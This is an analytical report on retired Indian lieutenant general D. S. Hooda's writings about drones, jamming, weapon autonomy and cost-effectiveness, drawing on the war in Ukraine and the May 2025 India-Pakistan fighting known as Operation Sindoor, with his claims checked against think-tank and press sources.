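# D. S. Hooda on Drones, Autonomy and the Lessons of Ukraine and Operation Sindoor

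## Who Hooda is, what he has written, and the weapons he writes about

Deependra Singh Hooda is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes on military strategy for Indian newspapers and think tanks. He headed the army's Northern Command, which faces both Pakistan and China, from June 2014 until he retired in November 2016. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he has written about how drones, missiles and military software are changing war and how India should respond. He draws mostly on the war in Ukraine and on four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India calls its part in that fighting Operation Sindoor.

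### Career

Hooda joined the 4th Battalion of the 4th Gorkha Rifles, an infantry regiment, in December 1976 and served for forty years. His official biography, the Delhi Policy Group's *Lt. Gen. Deependra Singh Hooda (Retd.)*, lists counterinsurgency postings in India's north-east, teaching at the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering, and service as the first chief logistics officer for the United Nations mission to Ethiopia and Eritrea. He also served in the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, where he was responsible for the readiness of the land-based nuclear force.

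He went to Jammu and Kashmir in 2012 as a corps commander and took over Northern Command two years later. On 18 September 2016, near the end of that posting, militants attacked an army post at Uri and killed 19 soldiers. On 29 September Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border that divides Kashmir, and raided targets up to a kilometre inside the Pakistani side. Indians call these raids the "surgical strikes". They made Hooda widely known, and Deccan Herald's *DS Hooda* credits him with planning and executing them.

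In February 2019 the Congress party, then in opposition, asked Hooda to head a task force on national security, and he wrote a National Security Strategy document that year. He co-founded the Council for Strategic and Defense Research, a New Delhi think tank, which says he directs its defence and security projects. At the Delhi Policy Group, an older New Delhi think tank, he was senior fellow for military strategy in 2022 and is now a distinguished fellow. He writes about drones with long experience of command, logistics and contested borders, but he left the army more than five years before the start of the war in Ukraine, which made cheap drones a mass weapon.

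### The texts

His writing on the subject consists of short policy briefs and newspaper pieces:

- 16 May 2022: Hooda's *Fighting Conventional Wars* (2022), a Delhi Policy Group brief on the first two and a half months of the war in Ukraine.
- 25 July 2022: the Delhi Policy Group's *Lessons from Ukraine*, his brief on deterrence, war aims, land power and the role of technology companies.
- 16 February 2023: the Delhi Policy Group's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023), his brief on the data, staff and organisation that military AI requires.
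- About 15 July 2023, day 506 of the war: an article in the Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru newspaper, on what Ukraine means for Indian military reform.
- Spring 2025, after 10 March and before Operation Sindoor: The Tribune's *Drones are changing war and India must catch up*, a column on drones in Ukraine.
- About July 2025, a little over two months after the operation: The Tribune's *The real drone war is yet to come*, a column on how India and Pakistan used drones against each other.
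- 6 October 2025: remarks on India's need for a drone strategy, which Krishnan (2025), in *India bets big on drones in push for military dominance*, reported for the German broadcaster DW.
- 16 March 2026: a Hindustan Times column on the Indian defence ministry's plan for the forces up to 2047, available in QOSHE's repost of *Compass to reshape India's military future* (2026).
- 20 March 2026: the Delhi Policy Group's *Defence Forces Vision 2047*, a longer brief on the same plan.

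Only the two Tribune columns are entirely about drones. The ten-page May 2022 brief has one sentence on them, and the July 2022 brief is about other things. The July 2023 Deccan Herald article has a section on drones. Hooda came to the subject gradually, as the war in Ukraine changed.

### The weapons

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft. A remote operator controls it, or it follows a pre-set route or its own software. Some drones cost more than a thousand times as much as others, so it helps to group them by range, cost and job.

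Small tactical drones are the cheapest. Many are commercial quadcopters, the four-rotor drones photographers use, with a grenade or other explosive attached. Front-line troops fly them to watch the enemy, direct artillery and strike targets. Hooda gives a price of under $1,000 in one Tribune column and $500 in the other. Purpose-built military models cost more. One of these, the Turkish Songar, which Pakistan used in May 2025, can carry a gun or a grenade launcher and has a range of about 10 km. Small drones matter chiefly for the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, because a platoon with its own camera in the air can look over the next ridge without asking a higher headquarters to do it.

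A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target and destroys itself. India's Harpy, an Israeli design, homes in on enemy radar emissions. The related Harop carries electro-optical sensors, in effect cameras, and can attack a wider range of targets. The smaller, Indian-made Nagastra-1 has a range of 30 km and a payload of up to 1.5 kg, according to an article reprinted in *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from DRDO, the Indian government's weapons-research agency. It can land by parachute if it finds no target. A munition that cannot be recovered may crash in an unintended place when it runs low on fuel. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) reports such a case, which Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff during Operation Sindoor, described in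 August 2026. He said a Harop ran low on fuel after failing to find a radar and accidentally hit the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha.

Long-range strike drones fly hundreds of kilometres to their target and explode there. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. It is slow and air defences often shoot it down, but Hooda puts its price at about $35,000, low enough that an attacker can send many and lose most of them. He says Ukraine has a series of such drones with ranges of up to 1,000 km.

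Stand-off weapons are missiles and guided bombs that a force launches from beyond the reach of most of the target's defences. India's BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that it developed with Russia, is the main Indian example. Each one weighs 2.5 tons, and India modified forty Su-30 fighters to carry it, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) recounts. For price Hooda points to two Russian missiles, the ground-launched Iskander and the air-launched Kh-22, at around $1 million each. (The Tribune prints the figure as $10,00,000, in the Indian grouping of digits.)

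| Weapon | Range | Price | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tactical drone | About 10 km for the Songar | $500 to $1,000 for a quadcopter | Watching, directing fire and striking at the front |
| Loitering munition | 30 km for the Nagastra-1; more for larger types | About $700,000 for a Harop | Waiting for radars and other valuable targets, then hitting them |
| Long-range strike drone | Up to 1,000 km for Ukrainian models | About $35,000 for a Shahed | Hitting fixed targets far behind the front, in numbers |
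| Stand-off weapon | Enough to keep the launcher away from most defences | About $1 million for an Iskander or Kh-22 | Fast, heavy strikes on bases and headquarters |

On these figures, one Harop costs as much as twenty Shaheds, or 1,400 quadcopters at $500 each. Drones are therefore not always cheap, and much of what Hooda says about India depends on that. The weapons are also not interchangeable, since a $500 quadcopter cannot reach an airbase and a missile is far harder to stop than a Shahed. The price gap still worries those who pay for air defence. In November 2026 N. S. Raja Subramani, the present Chief of Defence Staff, contrasted a "million-dollar missile" with a "$3,000 drone", and the Hindustan Times took its headline from his remarks, *'Million-dollar missile' vs '$3,000 drone'* (2026).

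A counter-drone system combines sensors, jammers, and guns or missiles to detect and stop drones. In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed aircraft or ships work with drones that take on the riskier tasks. For instance, a drone may fly ahead to find or distract air defences while the pilot of a crewed aircraft fires from further back.

### Jamming and autonomy

An ordinary drone depends on radio. It receives the operator's commands on one link, sends back video from its camera on another, and usually works out its position from satellite signals such as GPS. A jammer transmits noise on those frequencies, strong enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. The operator loses control of the drone if the command link is jammed, and can no longer see through its camera if the video link is jammed. In spoofing, the defender transmits false satellite signals that cause the drone to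 steer to the wrong place. Jamming and spoofing are both forms of electronic warfare, which means blocking or faking the radio, radar and satellite signals that weapons depend on.

Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by unreeling a thin optical fibre as they fly, which carries commands and pictures that would otherwise be sent by radio. Hooda notes in his spring 2025 column for The Tribune that jammers have no effect on these drones, but the fibre limits their range and can snag. Another way to deal with jamming is to give the drone a fixed route and sensors that track its own motion, which works against a fuel depot but not a moving tank. A third is to let onboard software do part of the operator's job.

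Autonomy is the extent to which a weapon can navigate, choose a target or attack without a human decision, and a weapon may do only one of these alone. A pilot who guides a drone by video until impact makes every decision in the attack. A Shahed on a pre-set route needs no steering, but a person picked its coordinates before launch. The Harpy has more autonomy, because its operators choose only the area and the kind of target, and the munition finds the particular radar. Newer systems add image recognition. Manoj Joshi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, describes a swarm of armed drones that the Indian Army acquired in February 2023. It can reportedly strike at least 50 km inside enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, using AI that runs on the drones themselves. Even when a drone can find and follow a tank, an army can leave the decision to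 destroy it to a person as long as the radio link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the drone must either abandon the attack or finish it alone. Hooda touches on this problem in his 2023 brief on military AI, where he asks how much autonomy to grant and how to keep humans in the decision loop.

### The two conflicts

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with an estimated 150,000 soldiers on four axes, the strongest towards Kyiv. The attack on the capital failed within weeks, and Russia moved its main effort to the Donbas, in the east. By July 2023, as Hooda wrote in the Deccan Herald, Ukrainian counterattacks had cut Russian-held territory from a peak of about 25 per cent of the country to roughly 16 per cent, and the front had come to resemble the trenches of the First World War. In March 2025 Russia pushed Ukrainian troops out of Kursk, a Russian border region they had entered the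 previous August. The war was in its fourth year when Hooda spoke to DW in October 2025.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India held Pakistan responsible. India launched Operation Sindoor on the night of 6 to 7 May, striking nine sites that it described as terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Its forces did not cross the border or the Line of Control, according to the government's account in the Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025). Pakistan replied with drones and missiles, India attacked Pakistani air defence radars, and on 10 May the Indian Air Force hit Pakistani airbases with stand-off weapons. The fighting stopped that day, after 88 hours according to ThePrint's *China is world leader in drones, Pakistan a peer*. The two sides still disagree about aircraft losses. The Carnegie Endowment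 article credits India with destroying at least five Pakistani jets and an early-warning aircraft, and notes that India has admitted "initial losses" without giving a number. Ali (2025), writing from the Pakistani side, says that Pakistan shot down six Indian fighters, three of them French-built Rafales.

### The evidence he uses

Hooda bases his briefs and columns on published reports, official statements and his judgement as a former commander, rather than data he has collected himself. Most of the July 2022 brief's eighteen endnotes cite news outlets such as CNN, Politico and the Associated Press. The spring 2025 column relies on think-tank research, citing an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute in London and a count of Russian strikes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It also takes drone production and delivery figures from Vladimir Putin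 and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, each of whom had reason to make his side's effort look large.

Hooda had less evidence for Operation Sindoor than for Ukraine. No independent observers tracked the drones over Punjab and Kashmir as journalists and researchers have in Ukraine, so his account of the fighting comes mainly from Indian military briefings and press reports. He usually acknowledges such limits. In May 2022 he called reports of low Russian morale one-sided and impossible to verify, though he then inferred poor morale from the troops' performance. In his later column for The Tribune, he writes that drones probably carried out some of the Indian strikes of 7 May, but that no official has confirmed it.

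Hooda gives endnotes for his figures but not for his recommendations, for example that a new weapon needs its own units or that a local commander needs more freedom to act. The reader has to judge these by his forty years of service and whatever evidence the two conflicts provide.

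## What he learns from the war in Ukraine

In the spring of 2022 Hooda was more interested in missiles than in drones. His May brief gave drones one sentence and dwelt on Russian tanks that Ukrainian soldiers had wrecked with portable anti-tank missiles, and on the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which sank after two Neptune anti-ship missiles hit it. He asked whether large platforms such as tanks and warships had a future but left the question open, since some experts blamed the Russian losses on poor planning and tactics while others wanted smaller, more agile systems. He also thought superior equipment had done little for Russia. Its newest tanks had failed to break through, its aircraft had made little difference, and he judged its electronic warfare ineffective.

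In the July 2022 brief for the Delhi Policy Group, he argued that land power decides wars, because both governments defined their aims as taking or retaking territory. Ukrainian air defences had forced the Russian air force to rely mainly on missiles fired from a distance. He judged that these strikes had neither crippled the Ukrainian army nor weakened civilian morale. That judgement is hard to reconcile with his later support for long-range drones, which would mean more strikes of this kind.

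Many in the Indian defence establishment doubted drones at the time. In February 2023, ThePrint's *What Russia-Ukraine war teaches us* cited a source who said that armed drones and loitering munitions could not function in airspace as heavily contested as that of India, China and Pakistan. The source added that Russia and Ukraine were by then shooting down most of the drones sent against them.

By July 2023 Hooda's emphasis had changed. In the Deccan Herald he described drone warfare on an unprecedented scale, mostly with affordable commercial models, and cited an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The estimate comes from RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, published that May, and according to the trade news site UAS Vision, its source was three unnamed Ukrainian officers. Hooda took the number as a sign of how widely the armies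 were using drones. RUSI gave it in a passage on Russian jamming. Russia had at least one major jamming system for roughly every 10 km of front. In that context, the losses are also evidence against Hooda's 2022 verdict that Russian electronic warfare did not work.

In 2023 Hooda wrote that possessing technology solved only part of the problem, and that Ukraine owed its tactical successes to inventive ways of using it. He had made much the same point about AI in February, when his brief for the Delhi Policy Group called harnessing technology a bigger challenge than obtaining it. He still ranked land power first.

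### How small drones took over the front

By spring 2025 Hooda was calling drone warfare a central feature of modern combat. His column for The Tribune supports that view with a short history of drones in the war. Both sides started with large, slow drones, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 for Ukraine and the Orion for Russia. Air defences could hit them easily, and they soon disappeared from the skies. They still had some early success. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, credits the TB2 with helping to wear down the columns advancing on Kyiv and to recapture Snake Island in the Black Sea.

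Smaller military drones came next, such as the Ukrainian Furia and the Russian Orlan-10. Hooda writes that the real change came when Ukraine began to adapt commercial drones by the thousand. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Chinese Mavic quadcopters let Ukrainian units see Russian columns 8 to 10 km away, starting in spring 2022. They write that first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, arrived in early 2023 and let units strike what they had found without waiting for artillery. That year, Hooda writes, the Ukrainian army raised over 60 special drone strike units, some inside combat brigades and some independent. Ukraine has since made uncrewed systems a separate branch of its armed forces, Molloy writes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre.

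The result was a much faster kill chain. Hooda says that soldiers often spot a target and direct fire on it within minutes or even seconds, and Kostiuk and colleagues report cycles of under five minutes for units with satellite links. He concludes that troops have to disperse and stay hidden, that massed surprise attacks become difficult, and that local commanders need authority to act because there is no time to ask for it. In May 2022 he had already written that a transparent battlefield made surprise extremely hard, and three years later he could point to the drone as the main cause. Kostiuk and colleagues add that soldiers now move in groups of two or three to avoid being a worthwhile target, and that constant observation also hampers supply and the evacuation of the wounded.

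Thousands of cameras produce more video than any headquarters can watch. Ukraine uses software called DELTA to merge drone video, satellite imagery and open-source intelligence into one live picture for commanders. Hooda mentioned DELTA in 2023 and cited it in 2025 as an example of the networking India will need. Kostiuk and colleagues agree that it is important, and argue that Ukrainian units benefited mainly from sorting and acting on information faster than the Russians, and less from seeing further. They also show how heavily this networking depends on Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Ukraine had about 5,000 terminals in the first months of the war and as many as 200,000 by October 2025, and one company decides where they work. In July 2022 Hooda had warned that foreign technology companies would side with their own governments in a war. He does not repeat that warning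 when he recommends a network like Ukraine's, where it applies most strongly.

Hooda uses Kursk to show what happens when jamming fails. He notes that observers attributed Russia's success there in March 2025 to the mass use of fibre-optic drones, and he quotes Ukrainian troops who called their retreat a "horror movie". Ukraine had tried such drones as early as 2022, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, but struggled to make them in quantity, and Russia stepped up production from November 2024. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, but the drone gives off no radio signal that could reveal its position, and it can fly along a trench or into a building without losing its connection. Most Russian models reach 10 to 25 km, far enough to attack the roads behind the front as well as the trenches. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely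 achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* dates systematic Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian supply routes to the same winter and spring.

Hooda credits uncrewed boats with sinking Russian warships and forcing much of the Black Sea Fleet to move to ports such as Novorossiysk. Drones did not do this alone. In his July 2022 brief, he described land-based Ukrainian missiles pushing the Russian navy away from the coast. Kostiuk and colleagues also treat sea drones as a complement to missiles and other naval weapons, and conclude that the boats secured Ukraine's export routes without giving it command of the sea.

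### How many drones, and how much damage

Hooda puts more weight on quantity than on any one design. In 2025 he cited the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's figure of 1.3 million drones delivered to Ukrainian troops in 2024, and Vladimir Putin's figure of nearly 1.4 million produced by Russia that year. For Ukraine, The Week's *Ukraine's optimisation of drone warfare and lessons for India* (2025) puts procurement in 2024 at over a million, and Kostiuk and colleagues put production of FPV drones alone at over 2 million. The figures differ partly because they variously cover production, purchases and deliveries to the front. Molloy reports that output of FPV drones reached 4.5 million in 2025.

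In his July 2025 column for The Tribune, Hooda writes that Ukraine and Russia are each estimated to have one to two million drones in their "inventory". He gives no source, and the range fits the yearly supply figures so closely that he has probably mistaken supply for stock. The difference is large because armies use up small drones almost as fast as they receive them. Molloy puts Ukrainian consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, a rate that would empty a store of 1.3 million in about six months. (Molloy's figure for 2024, 10,000 a month, looks far too low beside 1.3 million deliveries that year.)

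A large stockpile would also become outdated. Molloy writes that in 2023 the radio links of FPV drones worked mainly on two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz as pilots tried to escape jamming. An army that had filled its warehouses in 2023 would have owned drones that used the frequencies its enemy jammed best. The things to copy from Ukraine are therefore its rate of production and its ability to change the design while production runs.

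Hooda relies on RUSI's February 2025 estimate that tactical drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. The estimate comes from Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which draws on visits to five Ukrainian brigades and some assault units between November 2024 and January 2025. They describe the report as field notes rather than an academic study. The estimate also combines damaged and destroyed equipment, so a vehicle that mechanics could repair in a week counts the same as one that burned out.

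The figure of 60 to 70 per cent covers equipment but not soldiers. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of casualties to drones, and Kostiuk and colleagues report a rise from under 10 per cent in 2022 to more than 70 or 80 per cent by 2025, citing an interview with the commander of a Ukrainian drone platoon. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian units, and drone units have a reason to emphasise their own importance. The estimates still agree on a very large increase, and a share of "more than half" would support Hooda's argument just as well. The share also depends on what other weapons an army is firing. Molloy notes that Ukraine relied on FPV drones especially when it ran short of artillery ammunition, and a shortage of shells raises the drones' percentage even if they destroy no more than before.

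### Long-range drones in place of missiles

Hooda argues that India has too few conventional missiles for targets deep in enemy territory and that long-range strike drones can fill the gap. As evidence, he cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) of 8,484 long-range Russian strikes on Ukraine between September and December 2024, more than 90 per cent of them by drones.

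The count is plausible. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* lists over 14,700 attack drones launched from September 2022 to December 2024, more than half of them in the last four months, or at least 7,350. Ninety per cent of 8,484 is about 7,640. The Kyiv Independent's *28 drones intercepted, 46 lost in Russia's overnight attack on Ukraine* gives 2,023 drones for October and 2,576 for November, and Kulakova's *6,000 Attacks in 3 Months* gives over 6,000 missiles and drones for September to November. However, all these figures are for launches, and "strikes" suggests hits. CSIS found that around 90 per cent of the drones failed to reach their targets, so some 7,600 launches meant about 760 hits. About nine in ten Iskander and Kh-22 missiles got through, so missiles probably made far more than a tenth of the hits.

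Hooda also describes the Shaheds as mostly imported from Iran, which was out of date by 2025. Russia received its first Iranian drones in August 2022 and soon agreed a $1.75 billion deal to build them at home, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, from May 2025, describes mass production in Russia with Western electronics and Chinese components. The correction helps his argument, because it shows that Russia started with a foreign design and was producing it in large numbers within a couple of years.

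Hooda compares the price of a Shahed, $35,000, with that of a missile, about $1 million, which would buy 28 drones. Interception reduces the drones' advantage, as does the Shahed's smaller warhead, which weighs about 50 kg compared with 1,000 kg on the Kh-22. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* reports that the drones' hit rate had roughly doubled to 20 per cent by 2025, and some newer Russian versions carry about 90 kg. The table shows what $1 million buys on these figures, with the price of a Shahed held at $35,000.

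| Weapon | Number bought | Share that arrive | Hits | Explosive on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, 2024 | 28 | 10% | 2.8 | 140 kg |
| Shahed, 2025 | 28 | 20% | 5.6 | 280 kg |
| Shahed with heavier warhead, 2025 | 28 | 20% | 5.6 | About 500 kg |
| Kh-22 missile | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | About 950 kg |

Drones are the better choice for hitting many targets. CSIS also finds this, putting the cost of each target struck at $350,000 for drones and about $1 million for the Kh-22. The missile is better for delivering a greater weight of explosive. The drones' advantage depends heavily on the defence. Once defenders stop about 97 per cent of them, 28 Shaheds score fewer hits than one Kh-22. *From Shahed to Geran* records that Ukraine's monthly interception rate reached that level in May 2024, after which Russian engineers improved the drone's resistance to jamming.

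The inputs are rough. CSIS cites estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) gives $20,000 to $50,000. At $80,000 each, the price of one missile buys only 12 drones, and if one in ten arrived, they would do little better than the missile. The launch and interception data come from the Ukrainian air force, which has reason to report a high interception rate, and they do not separate Shaheds from the cheap decoys that fly with them. If many of the drones shot down were decoys, a larger share of the real Shaheds got through than the table shows.

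Even a drone that fails to reach its target can help the attacker, because it distracts air defence crews and may draw an expensive interceptor. Ukraine has found cheaper ways to respond. *The Drone Frontier* (Bedi and Singh 2026), a paper from an Indian joint-services think tank, describes a $2,500 interceptor drone that Ukraine was making at more than 1,500 a day by the end of 2025. Against a weapon like that, the attacker spends more than the defender on each exchange.

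Whether drones can make up for missing missiles depends on the target. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance notes that the basic Shahed has no camera or seeker. Its top speed is about 240 km/h, so it needs two hours to cover 480 km, and a mobile missile launcher may have left by then. Fuel and ammunition depots are better targets because they burn. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck hundreds of targets deep inside Russia in 2024* reports that Ukrainian drones set fire to at least 30,000 tons of ammunition in September 2024, though nobody could inspect the damage on the ground. Concrete aircraft shelters and buried headquarters usually require a heavier warhead, no matter how many small ones an air force can afford.

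Newer Russian versions overcome some of these limits. *From Shahed to Geran* describes drones that carry cameras and relay signals to one another, so an operator can watch live video and change the target in flight. It also describes jet-powered models that reach about 500 km/h. These additions presumably raise the price, and the relay works only when enough drones are in the air together.

Ukraine is a closer parallel to India's problem than Russia is, because it too was short of missiles. Kostiuk and colleagues find that repeated strikes by Ukraine's long-range drones kept up pressure on Russian logistics, while its few missiles delivered the decisive blows. They conclude that an effective force needs both. Russia has also used both. By October 2025 it was launching 5,300 attack drones a month, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, and its monthly ballistic missile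 launches had also risen, from 33 to 148. Long-range drones could therefore replace India's missiles against soft, fixed targets and help its missiles get through, but India would still need missiles for other targets. Drone strikes also take months to have their effect. Russia launched more than 54,000 attack drones in 2025, according to Slovo pro Slovo's *Russia carried out record-scale air attacks on Ukraine in 2025*, and Ukraine went on fighting, much as Hooda's July 2022 remark about missile strikes would suggest.

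### The dispute over whether drones have transformed war

Another retired Indian general, who commanded the army's Leh Corps during the 2020 crisis with China, offers the main objection to reading too much into Ukraine. Writing in the Deccan Herald, he argues that drones produced a stalemate by substituting for the aircraft, tanks and artillery that Ukraine lacked. By the time Ukraine had made up these shortages, drones had become an alternative that people now promote as the new way of war. On this view, an army that already has artillery and aircraft should be slow to copy Ukraine's reliance on drones.

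The objection explains well why Ukraine turned to drones, but it explains Russia's choice less well. Russia began the war with far more aircraft, tanks and guns and still chose to build drones by the million. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the failure of either side to win control of the air, which left drones to do work that aircraft might otherwise have done. They warn against treating small drones as a replacement for air power and regard them as a development of land warfare. That view fits Hooda's older belief in land power better than his 2025 columns make clear. If control of territory decides wars, a weapon that makes it deadly to cross open ground matters a great deal, even when it cannot take the ground itself.

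Molloy goes furthest the other way, concluding from interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and industry figures that the change is structural and will outlast the war. The interviews are good evidence of how quickly designs and tactics have changed, but weaker evidence about other wars, because the people with combat experience had all fought in this one and some of the others make drones for a living.

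The software has also changed less than talk of autonomous warfare suggests. Kostiuk and colleagues report that, up to the end of 2025, AI in Ukraine mostly sorted data, helped drones navigate and guided them over the last stretch to a target, while people still made the decision to kill. Units that used swarming software usually flew three to eight drones at a time. Soldiers at the front remained wary of larger swarms because communications were unreliable and costs were higher.

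In spring 2025 Hooda wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether drones have completely transformed future wars, though he had no doubt that they had become central to the war in Ukraine. His caution is sound, because much of what drones achieved there depended on air defences that kept both air forces away from the front. An air force that could bomb drone workshops, launch teams and supply roads at will would face a much weaker drone army than either side has faced in Ukraine.

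## What he learns from Operation Sindoor

After the fighting in May 2025, people in India began to call it South Asia's first drone war. Hooda thought this was an overstatement. In his July 2025 column for The Tribune, he agreed that India had won the exchange of drones but argued that neither side had yet used them on the scale that makes them important in Ukraine.

| Night | Where Pakistani drones appeared | Number | India's next strikes |
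|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 May | 15 places in Punjab, Jammu and Kashmir, Gujarat and Rajasthan | Not given | 8 May: radars and air defences at several sites, with one radar destroyed in Lahore |
| 8 to 9 May | 36 places, from Leh to Sir Creek | 300 to 400 | 9 May: four air defence sites, with at least one more radar destroyed |
| 9 to 10 May | 26 places, from Srinagar to Naliya | Not given | 10 May: missile strikes on airbases, after decoy drones and Harops |

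### Pakistan's drones

The counts of places and the estimate for the second night come from Indian military briefings, and Hooda leaves out some of what the officers said. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated*, the first night's attack used "drones and missiles". For the third night, the Embassy of India, Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 10, 2025)* (2025) lists armed drones, loitering munitions, long-range weapons and fighter aircraft. It also reports limited damage to equipment and personnel at four air force stations.

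Hooda mentions this damage alongside the drones, but the officers did not say which weapon caused it. In July General Chauhan said that none of the unarmed drones and loitering munitions Pakistan used on 10 May had damaged anything, military or civilian, according to The Week's *Op Sindoor shown why indigenous drones counter-unmanned aerial systems crucial*. His statement and the briefing can both be true only if missiles or aircraft did all the damage.

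Later Indian estimates of the number of drones are similar or higher. Narang (2025), in *Operation Sindoor – Turkish Drones Support to Pakistan*, estimates 300 to 500 a day. Philip Campose, a former vice chief of the Indian Army, counts a thousand over three nights, and the Carnegie Endowment article gives more than 600 at one point. Pakistan denied launching any drones before 10 May, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*. That denial is hard to accept because two Pakistani sources named the models their side had used in a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *India and Pakistan's drone battles mark new arms race in Asia* (2025), and another disputed only how many India shot down on 8 May.

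Hooda relies on press reports for his claim that most of the drones were unarmed. The Carnegie Endowment article supports him, describing mainly small drones that Pakistan sent to saturate and map India's defences. But some drones were armed. The Consulate General of India, Hong Kong's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)* (2025) mentions one that tried to reach the Bathinda military station, and others that Pakistan used alongside artillery on the Line of Control. Pakistan's military spokesman later said that dozens of armed drones had hovered over Indian cities, including New Delhi, according to Dawn's *India used drones to violate Pakistan airspace, intimidate civilians*. Ahmad (2026), of a think tank in Islamabad, goes further and claims precision strikes on Indian airfields, but gives no evidence of hits.

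Hooda's weakest claim is that India neutralised almost all the Pakistani drone attacks. On 9 May the officers said only that they had brought down "a number of" drones. Outlook Business' *Operation Sindoor 2.0* reports that guns brought down about 50 and "soft-kill" measures, such as jamming, stopped about 20. Those 70 are about a fifth of the 300 to 400 drones in the first count. The others may have flown home or crashed unseen, or the first count may have been too high. There is better evidence that the drones did little harm than that India stopped them, and unarmed drones would have done little harm even if India had not stopped them.

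### India's drones

Hooda describes India's drone strikes as fewer but more precise, and lists four loitering munitions: the Harpy, the Harop, the Polish Warmate and the Indian Nagastra-1. The Reuters report confirms the Harop and the Warmate, and mentions Indian-made drones without naming them. Campose adds the SkyStriker, an Israeli design that an Indian company helps build. He also writes that India used loitering munitions in the opening strikes of 7 May, which Hooda had thought likely but unconfirmed.

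India relied unusually heavily on drones on 8 and 9 May because it was keeping its pilots on the ground. Layton (2025), writing for the Royal Australian Air Force, says India suspended crewed flights for two days after Pakistan's air-to-air missiles surprised it on the first night. On 8 May it sent Harpys and Harops against about 11 sites, probably with Banshee target drones as decoys. A decoy can look like an attacking aircraft on radar, and if the defenders switch on their tracking radars in response, the Harpy can follow the signal.

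It is unclear how many radars India hit. On 8 May Indian officials said they had "reliably learnt" that an air defence system in Lahore had been neutralised, which Hooda reports as a destroyed radar. Pakistan admitted to four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment, according to The Express Tribune's *Indian drone attack causes damage in Lahore* (2025). On 9 May India claimed to have hit one radar in attacks on four sites. According to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, a January 2026 study by the Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires (CHPM), a Swiss institute, concluded that the loitering munitions hit at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article, whose author trained in Islamabad, says that no commercial satellite imagery confirms those two claims. India also listed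 both places among its targets for 10 May, so the drones may not have destroyed the radars there.

Hooda's figure of 48 Indian drones understates Pakistan's claims because it counts only one night. The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77* (2025) reports that by 9 May Pakistan claimed to have downed 77, all of them Harops. Pakistan's final claim was about 84. Some of these were probably Warmates, or decoys meant to draw fire.

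On 10 May India sent decoys and Harops ahead of its aircraft, which then launched BrahMos and SCALP cruise missiles and other stand-off weapons at Pakistani bases. India used roughly fifty long-range munitions, according to the CHPM study cited in The Week's *India's S-400 ambushed PAF* (2026). The Indian Air Force assessed that they destroyed four or five F-16s on the ground, along with an early-warning aircraft, a transport, two radars, two command centres and a missile battery. Ahmad maintains that none of the drones reached its target that morning. Even if he is right, the missiles reached theirs, and the drones may have helped by occupying the defenders. The CHPM study, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *IAF got air superiority over Pakistan during Operation Sindoor*, calls missiles with ranges of 250 to 600 km "the spearhead" of both air forces' operations. On that evidence, drones played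 a supporting role in the most damaging attack of the conflict.

### Why he calls it a beginning

Hooda concludes that India "did come out on top in the brief drone war", but that drone warfare in both India and Pakistan is "still at a nascent stage". As in his writing on Ukraine, he considers scale more important than technology, arguing that drones change war once infantry units have thousands of cheap ones and work out their own tactics. India and Pakistan mostly used drones as a specialist weapon under central control.

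The figures support his point about small drones. By the figure he cites, Ukrainian troops received about 3,500 a day in 2024, so Pakistan's largest raid would have equaled a few hours' supply. The raid looks larger compared with Russia's long-range attacks, which used about 170 drones a day in October 2025. But Russia's drones carried warheads of 50 kg or more, while most of Pakistan's carried no payload.

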